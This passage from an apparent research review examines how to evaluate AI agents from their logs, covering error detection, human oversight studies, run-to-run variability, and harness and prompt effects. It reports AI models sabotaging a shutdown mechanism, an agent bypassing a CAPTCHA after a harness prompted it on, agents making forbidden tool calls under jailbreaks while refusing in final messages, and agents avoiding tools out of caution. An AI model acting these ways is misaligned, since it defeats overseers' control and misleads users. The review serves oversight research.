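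Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), who work for the software company Deepchecks, tested newer models on TRAIL in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*. They compared a single pass, in which a model reads the whole log at once and lists the errors, with their own system, which uses GPT-5.4 to judge each step separately and then assess the run as a whole. The first row shows the best model from the original 2025 study for historical comparison.

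| Reader | Research: right location | Research: right location and type | Coding: right location | Coding: right location and type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, single pass (2025) | 54.6% | 18.3% | 23.8% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single pass | 33.6% | 10.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, single pass | 25.9% | 8.7% | 7.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4, single pass | 29.2% | 14.6% | 7.0% | 1.4% |
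| GPT-5.4 in Deepchecks' system | 82.3% | 61.6% | 86.0% | 63.8% |

Surprisingly, the newer models did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro in a single pass, possibly because of how the scores are defined. Madvil and colleagues measure the share of a reader's *reported* errors that match the experts' labels. A model that reports more errors can therefore score lower, even if some of the extra ones are real errors that the experts overlooked.

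Under the same definition, missed errors don't lower the scores, so a reader that reported only one obvious error per run could score 100%. Madvil and colleagues also report an F1 score for error types, which penalises misses but does not account for location. The system raised GPT-5.4's F1 score from 0.43 to 0.55 on research and from 0.50 to 0.70 on coding, a much smaller gain.

One run shows why a reader needs to judge a log both step by step and as a whole. An agent had to find two airflow figures in a YouTube video and made them up. Judging each step separately revealed the invented figures and a badly formatted tool call, but not that the agent had searched poorly and kept repeating failed attempts. Judging the whole run revealed all of these problems except the formatting error.

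Madvil and colleagues conclude that the method of reading limits accuracy, rather than the model's ability. This seems right for locating errors, and it fits AISI's experience with single messages. FaithDetector, which checks a final report claim by claim, also beat the same model given a vague request. But Deepchecks was testing its own system, which had more detailed instructions and more model calls than the single-pass readers. However, the comparison favoured the 2026 single-pass readers in one way, by excluding logs that were too long for them, including 23% to 29% of the coding runs.

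### Human readers

People are the usual check on all these models, but they rarely read a whole log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich mention interviews in which 17 developers described spot-checking their agents, and a study of four engineers whose attention declined as a task went on.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. Participants used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that displays its plan, actions and screenshots. In the first study, they asked it how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer.

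An agent can make an important assumption without drawing attention to it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a new benchmark, AgentMonBench, that tests whether automated monitors can find such choices and the evidence for them.

In the second study, participants used different summaries to judge finished tasks. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they had a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so this is only weak evidence that the checklist works better. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. Someone reading the log for order 17 could make the same mistake, because looking up an order and then refunding it seems sensible even if the delivery date rules out a refund.

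The third study compared an ordinary log with an interface that linked such a checklist to the log. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, or two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that this gain came entirely from judging correct answers. Participants rejected two correct answers with the ordinary log and none with the new interface, but they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface.

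When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new interface, averaging 4.82 out of 7 compared with 3.64 for the ordinary log. They were also faster when they caught an error, taking 230 seconds instead of 271. With 12 participants, all of these effects are uncertain, and only the interval for misplaced confidence excludes zero, barely.

This may be partly because the researchers built the checklist from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick beside it. Participants also had only about five minutes per task, so the study is better evidence about busy users than about professional auditors.

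### Correcting a measured rate

If an evaluator knows a scanner's error rates, they can correct its results. Let p be the true share of transcripts with some behaviour, s the share of those that the scanner flags, and f the share of the other transcripts that it flags by mistake. The total share flagged is then

q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the shop wants to know how often employees talk its refund agent into breaking the 30-day rule. A scanner flags 800 of 10,000 transcripts, so q is 0.08. To measure its errors, the shop runs it on 200 transcripts that people have labelled. It flags 90 of the 100 with a broken rule and 5 of the 100 without, so s is 0.90 and f is 0.05:

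p = (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 0.035

The best estimate is therefore about 353 cases, not 800. The scanner has found 318 of them, missed 35 and raised 482 false alarms.

However, this estimate is very uncertain. Five false alarms in 100 transcripts are compatible with an actual false-alarm rate anywhere from 1.6% to 11.3%. At 1.6%, the corrected share would be 7.2%. At 8% or above, the formula gives zero or less, so false alarms alone could explain every flag. If the shop had labelled 2,000 transcripts without a broken rule and found 100 false alarms, the range for p would narrow to roughly 2% to 5%. When a behaviour is rare, labelling more transcripts without it improves the estimate most.

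The formula also assumes that the scanner makes errors at the same rate on the new logs as on the labelled ones. This is doubtful when an evaluator compares models, since a scanner may detect one model's way of refusing and miss another's. The shop could avoid the assumption by labelling random samples of the flagged and unflagged transcripts from the 10,000. But the unflagged sample would need to be large, because 300 unflagged transcripts would contain only about one missed case.

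None of this is necessary if the question is whether something ever happened. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that deletes a database. One confirmed case is enough, so the evaluator should choose a scanner that rarely misses a case and check what it flags by hand.

The correction also treats the human labels as true. Kirgis and colleagues labeled 25 of the 50 τ-bench Airline tasks as flawed and the Amazon team labeled 24, but they disagreed about nine tasks. Either set of labels could be used to estimate the share of flawed tasks, but the choice could change whether a particular failure is judged to be the agent's fault.

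## Does the same agent leave the same log twice?

Even when read correctly, a log describes only one run. Given the same request again, the agent may call different tools, or call the same tools with different arguments. To learn how an agent usually behaves, an evaluator therefore needs to know how much its logs vary and why.

### Where the differences come from

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, sort the causes by the part of the system in which they arise. The best known is sampling. A model gives every possible next token a score z, and the software that generates the text turns these scores into probabilities:

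p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which controls how strongly the probabilities favour the highest score. In Hydari and Iqbal's example with four tokens, the highest-scoring token has an 87% chance at a temperature of 0.5, 64% at 1 and 45% at 2. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities.

Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one different draw can change everything after it. In a chat, this might only affect the wording, but in the refund agent it could turn a request to refund order 17 into a request to refer the case to a person. The tool would then return a different result, and the rest of the log would differ too.

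Another cause is rounding. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it rounds 100.8 up to 101.

Providers process requests from many users in batches. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the order of the additions depends on the batch size, so the same request can get slightly different scores depending on how busy the service is. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one comes first. Willison, who blogs about programming with language models, quotes an analysis in which Thinking Machines Lab attributes inconsistent output from hosted models mainly to varying load.

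The environment can change as well, sometimes because of the first run. If the agent refunds order 17 and the shop repeats the request, the database will show that the customer already has the money. If the refund fails and the shop tries again 22 days later, the lamp will be outside the 30-day limit. Timeouts, retries and saved memories can also change the second run.

A provider can update the model or its servers between runs. If the model's name stays the same, the two logs may not show the change.

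### Temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero makes the software choose the top-scoring token every time. This removes the random draw but none of the other causes of differences between logs.

In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, two experiments at temperature zero differed only in what happened after a failed first attempt. The first attempts should have had the same results, but on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) they passed in one experiment and failed in the other. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), a baseline agent succeeded on 88 of 100 tasks in one execution and 91 in the next, but 15 tasks changed result, six from success to failure and nine from failure to success.

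An auditor also can't assume that the temperature in a log is the one the model used. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, reports that the logs for two Claude models recorded a temperature of zero even though the harness never sent one. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) notes that direct control over sampling is now unavailable or discouraged on leading models.

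Someone who runs a model on their own servers can make its output more repeatable by using software that performs the additions in the same order for every batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes such a system, which slowed the model by about 34% on average. The system can also fix the random draws, so output repeats even at higher temperatures, but it can't stop a database from changing. Replaying recorded outputs avoids all of these problems but doesn't run the model.

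### Two measures of similarity

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, uses one measure for the order of the tools and another for their arguments.

*Tool sequence similarity* (TSS) counts how many tool names someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one run's sequence into the other's. This count is the edit distance. For runs with sequences s and s′,

TSS = 1 − EditDist(s, s′) / max(|s|, |s′|)

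where |s| is the number of calls in s. With more than two runs, TSS is the average over all pairs.

Suppose the shop gives its agent two more tools, one that reads the refund policy and one that emails the customer. In run A, the agent looks up the order, reads the policy, issues the refund and sends an email. In run B, it makes the same calls in the same order but doesn't read the policy. Deleting one call turns the first sequence into the second, and the longer one has four calls, so TSS is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

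*Argument consistency* (AC) compares the arguments of two calls. If F and F′ are their sets of argument names and values, the score is

AC = |F ∩ F′| / |F ∪ F′|

The score is the number of argument-value pairs that both calls contain, divided by the number of distinct pairs across the two calls. Suppose the refund call in run A includes the order number, the amount and a reason, while the call in run B leaves out the reason. The calls share two of three pairs and score 0.67. If the reason is instead worded differently in run B, the two versions count as separate pairs, so the calls share two of four and the score falls to 0.5.

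For whole runs, Yagubyan matches calls by position and averages the scores, so one skipped call can have a large effect. Run B's refund is its second call, so AC compares it with run A's policy check, and run B's email with run A's refund. If those mismatched calls share no arguments and the lookups are identical, AC for the two runs is only 0.33. Yagubyan acknowledges that the measure mixes differences in arguments with differences in sequence.

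### 1,140 runs on office tasks

Yagubyan gave six models 19 tasks, such as finding a contact's address and emailing them, and ran each model on each task ten times at a temperature of 1. The tools were simulated and always gave the same result for the same input, so the environment didn't change between runs.

Mean TSS was 0.87 and mean AC was 0.69. Yagubyan concludes that agents reliably choose the same tools in the same order but vary in how they fill in the arguments. The conclusion about tools holds for most of the models, although Llama 3.3 70B scored only 0.71 on TSS. The gap between the two means is less meaningful than it looks because the measures aren't on the same scale. Agents choose from only ten tool names, but they can word the same email in many ways, and AC counts any difference in wording as a mismatch.

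When runs differed, the first difference appeared within the first two calls 60% of the time. Yagubyan suggests that comparing just those calls with a reference run would detect most of the variation. But even the hard tasks took only three calls on average, which left few later calls where a first difference could appear. The result is therefore weak evidence about a coding agent that makes 59 calls in a session.

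The wording of the request mattered more. On ambiguous tasks such as "What should I focus on this week?", AC was 0.52 and TSS was 0.79, compared with 0.72 and 0.89 on the rest. This makes sense because several approaches to an ambiguous request can be equally good, but the comparison includes only four such tasks.

### Do newer models vary less?

The models in that study included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are old by 2026 standards. The closest newer test is *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), which ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 invented cases in July 2026. Half the cases were suspicious transactions and half were errors in financial data. The table gives the average share of a case's runs that matched the most common version, excluding cases with invalid records.

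| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tool names, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tool names, arguments and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

With three runs, a case scores at least 33% even if every run is different, so the last row is closer to the minimum than it looks. Even among cases where all three decisions agreed, the full record of calls varied in about two thirds.

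Unlike Yagubyan's TSS and AC, which give partial credit, these scores count two runs as different if a single argument changes. Requiring more fields to match can never raise the score, so the fall from the second row to the third was nearly certain, and only its size is informative. Still, the results give no reason to think that newer models have stopped varying between runs.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used the same edit-distance formula as Yagubyan on 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Agents attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. They chose similar kinds of action from run to run, but the order varied more. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to solve a task.

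### 8,000 searches

An agent whose actions vary a lot between runs may be unsure what to do, so variation may be a warning sign. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested this on agents that could search for documents, read them and submit an answer. Four models answered 200 HotpotQA questions ten times each at a temperature of 0.7.

Mehta called a question consistent if its ten runs contained at most two different sequences of actions, and inconsistent if they contained four or more. The last column gives the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy after controlling for the question's difficulty. A negative number means more variation was associated with fewer correct answers.

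| Model | Average number of sequences | Correct, consistent questions | Correct, inconsistent questions | Correlation, controlling for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.01 |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 85.9% | 53.1% | −0.16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 86.5% | 41.2% | −0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 82.3% | 64.7% | −0.16 |

Question difficulty could explain the strong link between variation and error in the third and fourth columns, because a hard question could make an agent both search in more ways and be more likely to get the answer wrong. Mehta measured difficulty by how often the four models answered a question correctly. On the easy questions, the gap in accuracy shrank to 17 percentage points for Gemini, 11 for Llama and 7 for GPT-5, and disappeared for Claude.

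According to Mehta's abstract, the gap remains after controlling for difficulty, but this is true for only three of the four models. The control is also rough, because it estimates difficulty from the same answers it is supposed to help explain. A fairer control would use other models or people to estimate each question's difficulty.

Consistency was a poor sign of accuracy on the hard questions. The agent was consistent in 61 combinations of model and hard question, but in 52 of them most of its answers were marked wrong. About 30% of those 52 cases were scoring mistakes, such as rejecting "Pasek and Paul" when the expected answer was "Pasek & Paul". In the rest, the agent kept making the same error, so ten matching logs would have been misleading evidence of accuracy.

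These agents also differed in when their runs diverged. Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on half of the questions, but Claude's and GPT-5's had done so on only 4% to 6%. Checking only the first two calls would therefore miss most of the variation in some models.

Mehta repeated 20 of the questions at temperature zero, five times each. Claude and Gemini followed a single sequence on every question, while GPT-5 averaged 1.4 distinct sequences per question and Llama 2.3. Lowering the temperature can clearly help, although small numerical differences have little opportunity to compound in a short search task with three tools.

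### Are different arguments harmless?

Yagubyan also scored every run as correct or incorrect. Model-task combinations with high TSS succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for those with low TSS. AC did not correlate significantly with success (r = 0.12, p = 0.31), and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign.

The data don't support so strong a claim. Those two numbers give a 95% interval for the correlation of roughly −0.11 to 0.34, which includes the 0.32 that Yagubyan found for TSS. The scoring rules also checked the most important arguments, such as an email's recipient or a meeting's date. A run with the wrong recipient counted as a failure, so under the study's scoring, some differences in arguments were harmful. The study found that the total amount of variation did not predict success, probably because most of it was in wording.

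Some differences are harmless. *Switchcraft* (2026) gives the example of an agent that calculates sales tax for three cities, where "Illinois" and "IL" mean the same thing and the order of the three calls doesn't matter. But AC gives every argument equal weight. Suppose the shop runs the request for order 17 ten times, and each run makes the same lookup and then a refund call with an order number, an amount and a reason.

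| What happens in the ten runs | TSS | AC |
|---|---|---|
| Every run refunds €40, with the reason worded differently each time | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Nine runs refund €40 and one refunds €400, all with the same reason | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The overpayment gets the better score because it affects only 9 of the 45 pairs of runs, while the harmless rewording affects all of them. An auditor who used AC to decide which cases to investigate first would look at the harmless rewording before the overpayment.

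These mistakes are common enough to matter. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most frequent violation in Rabanser and colleagues' customer-service tests, as judged by a language model that read the runs. Benchmarks often don't check these arguments directly. *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) points out that existing tests either combine arguments into a single score for the call or reveal a wrong value only through the outcome of the task.

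Changing a tool call's argument can also change what an agent learns without changing its decision. In one of Khatchadourian's *DFAH-Bench* cases, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and referred the problem to a person each time. In two runs, its search of earlier fixes returned an entry about 50 similar cases. In the other, it used a slightly different search term and found nothing. Someone who compared only the decisions and tool names would conclude that the agent had the same evidence each time.

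It is better to compare arguments field by field. For a refund, the order number, amount and receiving account should match exactly. A program can convert dates and place names to a standard form before comparing them, and a person can read the free text where it matters. Khatchadourian sensibly warns that such conversions should remove differences in format, not drop fields just to make the runs agree more often.

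### One run or a tendency

If the record is complete and accurate, one log can show what the agent did in that run, for example that it refunded €400 on order 17 at a certain time. If the shop later repeats the request 100 times and the agent refunds €40 every time, the customer still received €400 in the first run.

The log of one run can't show how often the agent would do the same thing under the same conditions. One wrong refund proves that the agent can make this mistake, but it might make it in every second run or in one of every ten thousand. Investigators also tend to open a log because something went wrong, so the runs they read are unlikely to be typical.

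A few matching logs don't prove that an agent always acts the same way, either. Khatchadourian considers an agent that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Three runs will all agree 73% of the time, and even eight runs will 43% of the time. If the shop tested its agent three times and saw three correct refunds, it could easily have missed an error that affects one customer in ten.

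Logs can also match across runs when they are incomplete. Khatchadourian deleted the first call from each of 48 records, and then all the calls, and the repeated runs still agreed perfectly. A harness that always drops the same kind of call would also produce matching logs.

An agent's overall score can be stable even when its results on individual tasks vary between runs. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding agent's average quality score barely changed over five runs of the same benchmark. Yet of 32 test scenarios, it passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. A single log from any of those 16 could have shown either a pass or a failure.

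The strongest current models also get different results when they repeat a task. *Unsatz* (2026) tests agents on scientific discovery in simulated worlds. GPT-6 Astra attempted 20 of these worlds three times and solved 11, 13 and 13. It solved eight worlds in every attempt, four in none, and the other eight in only some. The random noise in the worlds also changed between attempts, so the model may not have caused all of this variation.

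To settle a dispute about order 17, the shop needs the log of that run and the payment service's records. It needs many runs to support a claim that its agent follows the 30-day rule, all on requests the agent should refuse and with the simulated orders reset each time. It also has to test again whenever the model, harness or settings change, because the earlier runs came from a system it no longer uses.

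## Do conclusions from logs hold for other models and prompts?

A shop that has thoroughly tested its refund agent may later switch to a cheaper model or add a sentence about customer satisfaction to the system prompt. Before it relies on the old results, it needs to check whether logs from the two systems are comparable, because they may differ only in how the harnesses write them. If the logs are comparable, the shop still has to check whether the agent behaves the same way.

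### Converting logs to a common format

Researchers who compare harnesses usually convert all the logs to one format first. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) needed a separate parser for each of three agents. Two of the agents saved structured files. For the third, the researchers searched the text for tool names and treated whatever came before each one as the reasoning behind the call. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) reduces every entry to just a role, such as user or tool, and a piece of text.

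| What differs | Usual conversion | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names | Sort calls into categories such as reading and editing | An edit made through a general command tool counts as "running a command" |
| Reasoning | Put it in one "thought" field | The field mixes reasoning with ordinary messages |
| Errors | Infer success or failure from the result's text | An unfamiliar error counts as a success |
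| Subagents | Record the start of a subagent as one step | The subagent's own calls are missing |

*AgentLogs* (2026) collects sessions from coding agents that run on GitHub's servers, and these logs include reasoning text. According to *TraceLab* (2026), the logs that Claude Code and Codex save contain only encrypted reasoning. Counting how often each agent gave a reason would mostly measure this difference in storage. Claude Code's logs also don't report reasoning tokens separately, as Codex's do, so an auditor can't always use token counts to tell whether reasoning is missing.

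*From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) fills the "thought" field with the model's reasoning if the log has any, and otherwise with its ordinary message. This makes the logs look uniform, but an analyst comparing the "thoughts" of two models may be comparing one model's reasoning with the other's message to its user.

Converting a log can also hide errors. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) uses rules to detect warnings and errors in each result, and marks any step that matches no rule as "ok". If the payment service replied "declined" and no rule covered that word, the converted log for order 17 would show a successful refund.

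Subagents are harder because their actions may be in a different file. *Agentic process evidence* proposes a format with one log per session and an optional field naming the parent session. If the refund agent delegated the refund to a subagent and the harness left that field blank, the main log would contain no refund, and the subagent's log would look like an unrelated run. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) describes a program that translates logs from several harnesses into common categories and labels the start of a subagent, but an analyst would still need the subagent's own log to learn what it did.

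A log can name the wrong model. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026) describes a test that sent 60 requests from Claude Code through a gateway, a program that routes requests to providers. Claude Code's transcript listed Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model for all 60, but the gateway recorded MiniMax-M2.7, the model its routing rule had selected. An auditor with only the transcript would probably have drawn conclusions about the wrong model.

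### Comparing models in different harnesses

Even a perfect conversion would not remove the harness's influence on the agent. The harness controls what the model sees, how errors are returned and when the run stops. If GPT runs in Codex and Claude runs in Claude Code, a difference in behaviour could come from the model, the harness or the combination. This applies to the spread between models in OverclaimBench, because the proprietary models ran in their own companies' harnesses.

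Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in four shared harnesses, and also ran Claude and GPT in their own companies' harnesses. These are the numbers of tasks solved out of 63 on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks:

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
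| PI | 19 | 38 |
| Own company's harness | 31 | 35 |

Only one run per task counted, so Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands and Astra's four-task lead in the companies' own harnesses could both be chance. But the change from Claude's lead in OpenHands to a 19-task lead for Astra in PI is hard to explain by chance, even though it is the largest such contrast in the table. A company's own harness was not always the best for its model. Claude did best in Claude Code on the other two benchmarks but not on this one, and Codex never gave Astra its highest score.

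Running every model in one harness gives them the same tools and rules, but those rules may suit some models better than others. The PI harness sets no time limit on commands by default, so a command that hangs can block the run until the task's deadline. Astra set its own limits on more than half of its PI commands. Kimi K3 ran the same faulty image-editing command in both PI and openJiuwen. openJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds and returned a timeout, and Kimi then diagnosed the problem and finished the task. In PI, the command never returned. The PI log therefore doesn't show that Kimi was unable to recover, because it never had a chance to try.

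A shared harness can also impair a model without leaving an obvious sign, for example by failing to send back the model's encrypted or signed reasoning. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) reports that Codex discarded the signatures on Claude's reasoning, so a translation service removed the reasoning itself. Claude Code sent back summaries of GPT-5.5's reasoning, but none of the 12 encrypted blocks the researchers checked. They excluded both pairings from their benchmark. Otherwise, the loss of earlier reasoning might have looked like a weakness of the model.

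A model can have similar success rates in two harnesses but succeed on different cases. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) ran models on the same 570 cases in Inspect and in a harness associated with each model's developer. DeepSeek succeeded 4.4 percentage points more often in its own harness and GLM 6.8 points less often, while Claude, GPT and Qwen showed no clear difference. Yet Qwen's results differed between harnesses on 134 cases, with 75 successes only in Qwen Code and 59 only in Inspect. Some of these results would probably have changed on a rerun in the same harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) therefore uses plain reruns as its baseline, and still finds harness effects in particular model-harness pairings, in directions that vary with the model.

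The harness can change an agent's conduct as well as its success rate. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs. In all three harnesses they compared, Astra stopped and asked the user to solve it. PI and DeepSeek Harness ended the run there, but openJiuwen automatically prompted the model twice to continue the original task. Astra then installed a speech recogniser, transcribed the audio version of the CAPTCHA and passed the test.

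Someone who read only the openJiuwen log might conclude that Astra bypasses security checks, while someone who read only the PI log might conclude that it leaves them to people. Both logs are accurate, but to interpret the openJiuwen log correctly, a reader would have to notice that the harness had written the message telling Astra to continue.

Some evidence suggests that the harness affects how models rank on compliance. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on banking conduct rules in five harnesses, with 156 cases for each pairing of model and harness. Qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant model when a reviewer checked its work (93.6%) and the least compliant when it had to search for the policy (82.1%). However, the test of whether harness effects differed between models gave p = 0.07, and the intervals of neighbouring models overlapped, so the exact rankings are uncertain.

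### Six models under three system prompts

*Mind the GAP*, based on data from February 2026, shows how much the system prompt can affect tool calls even when the model and harness stay the same. The researchers gave six models simulated tools in six fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. In seven scenarios per field, a user asked the agent to do something it was not allowed to do, such as retrieve patient records. Most scenarios used a jailbreak, a manipulation such as a false claim of authority or an invented emergency.

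The neutral system prompt told the agent to use its tools to help. A second version added a safety reminder to verify that an action was authorised before calling a tool, and a third told the agent to call tools proactively. The researchers also varied the wording of the request and the level of monitoring. They ran each combination three times, which gave 13,533 usable runs of these scenarios.

The table shows how often the agents made no forbidden tool call, and how often they made one but refused the request in their final message.

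| Model | No forbidden call: neutral | Safety reminder | Use tools proactively | Refusal plus forbidden call: neutral | Safety reminder | Use tools proactively |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 21% | 7% | 28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 4% | 5% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 4% | 7% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 8% | 6% | 9% |
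| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 7% | 4% | 8% |

The rate at which Claude avoided forbidden calls changed by 21 points between prompts, and GPT-5.2's changed by 57. The ranking also changed, with DeepSeek the worst of the six under the neutral prompt and the second best under the prompt that encouraged tool use. Two evaluators who each used only one prompt could have reached quite different conclusions about the same models.

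With the safety reminder, 219 runs, about 5%, still contained both a refusal and a forbidden call. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its final message in 266 runs but had made a forbidden call in 211 of them. Someone who searched the final messages for refusals would have counted all 266 runs as safe.

The researchers describe the refusals and forbidden calls as simultaneous, but they scored the refusal in the final message, after the tool calls had ended. Some agents may have retrieved the data, then concluded that they should not share it and refused. Their refusal to share it would then be genuine, although they had already accessed it. The study's measure excludes runs where the final message disclosed the personal data the researchers planted.

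Much of the difference between models comes from how often they avoid tools altogether. Claude made no tool calls in 74% of runs with the neutral prompt. Among runs with at least one call, only 24% of Claude's had no forbidden calls, compared with 11% to 15% for the other models. The safety reminder also worked by reducing tool use, raising GPT-5.2's share of runs without any calls from 22% to 67%. DeepSeek's odd improvement also came mostly from making fewer calls.

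The researchers infer that Claude's advantage comes mainly from avoiding tools, not from better judgement about policy. This may be too harsh, because refusing without calling a tool is the right response when a user asks for forbidden data, and looking only at runs with calls excludes these refusals. Distinguishing good judgement from excessive caution would require knowing how often each model completed legitimate requests. The study included such requests but mainly reports how often they led to forbidden calls.

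The results also varied by field. With the neutral prompt, agents avoided forbidden calls in an average of 56% of employment runs and 20% of education runs. The order of difficulty differed between models, although the paper claims that no model reverses it. GPT-5.2 did better on infrastructure (38%) than on pharmaceuticals (16%) or finance (26%), while Claude did worst on infrastructure. A model's results in one field therefore may not reliably predict how it will compare with other models in another.

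### New wording and new instructions

The additions in *Mind the GAP* told the agent to do different things. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning seems to matter less. *ManagerBench* (2025) used GPT-4o to paraphrase the goals in scenarios that pit safety against business objectives, and the scores of four models changed by at most 5, but telling the models to prioritise those objectives significantly reduced safety.

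*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Seed 2.1 Turbo with reworded requests, reworded system prompts and irrelevant records in a different order. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect, but most of the comparisons were too imprecise to rule out an effect of more than 5 points, and the paper tested only one rewrite of each kind. *Mind the GAP* compared requests that named the tools with requests that only described the goal, and found a significant difference, of 10 points, for only one model, GPT-5.2.

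Larger changes to the prompt have had larger effects. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) reran tests of phone-operating agents with a strict prompt and a minimal one, on about 200 cases each.

| Model | Safe actions, strict prompt | Safe actions, minimal prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 38.5% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 56.0% | 30.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 53.3% | 40.0% |
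| Kimi 2.5 | 33.0% | 19.5% |

GPT-5.5 went from fourth place to first, although its final lead over Gemini is too small to mean much. The two prompts also had different reference labels, so the fall in scores reflects both a change in behaviour and a change in what counted as safe.

How much safety instructions help depends on the test. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review, notes that they reduced unsafe behaviour by only 5% to 10% in several benchmarks. The reminder in *Mind the GAP* reduced it by 15 to 42 points, perhaps because an agent in that test could avoid every violation by doing nothing. Effects can also vary between models, as with the closing prompts that made some models' final reports more honest and others' less honest.

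Safety scores can also depend on the format of the answer. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) cites work by Gringras in which switching the same questions from multiple choice to open answers shifted safety scores by 5 to 20 points. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) recommends testing both formats and evaluating the model, prompt and scaffold (also called the harness) as one system. Even if a model correctly ticks "no refund" for a lamp delivered 45 days ago, the shop still has to test whether the agent refuses to call the refund tool.

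### How a new instruction can overturn a motive

In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so that they could keep solving maths problems. OpenAI's o3 did so often. The agents had instructions to finish the problems, and being shut down would have prevented that. A log of an agent disabling a shutdown script could therefore reflect those instructions or a drive for self-preservation.

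In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, researchers tried to separate these explanations by changing the instructions. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times with each version of the prompt and counted how often it immediately complied with the shutdown.

| What the prompt said | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| The model must allow a shutdown | 84% |
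| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |

The researchers counted any action other than complying as non-compliance, including looking at files or trying to save the answers, so Gemini's 93% non-compliance rate in the first row is not a rate of sabotage. Gemini complied every time when the shutdown came after it had finished the problems. In the non-compliant runs of the second version, its reasoning was about completing the task or saving its progress.

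These results are strong evidence against a drive to stay on that overrides clear instructions in this test, but they don't rule out a weaker one. Palisade's clarified prompts did not eliminate resistance, and Google DeepMind confirmed that they worked less well than Google DeepMind's prompts. A commenter on the post objected that a model might still recognise that staying on would help with its goals, but give more weight to an explicit order. That seems consistent with the data, and the objection matters because developers can't anticipate every harmful shortcut when they write a prompt.

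*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a philosophical assessment, accepts that the evidence suggests some systems resist shutdown in some situations. It calls for separate support for the claim that future systems will resist when the result would be catastrophic.

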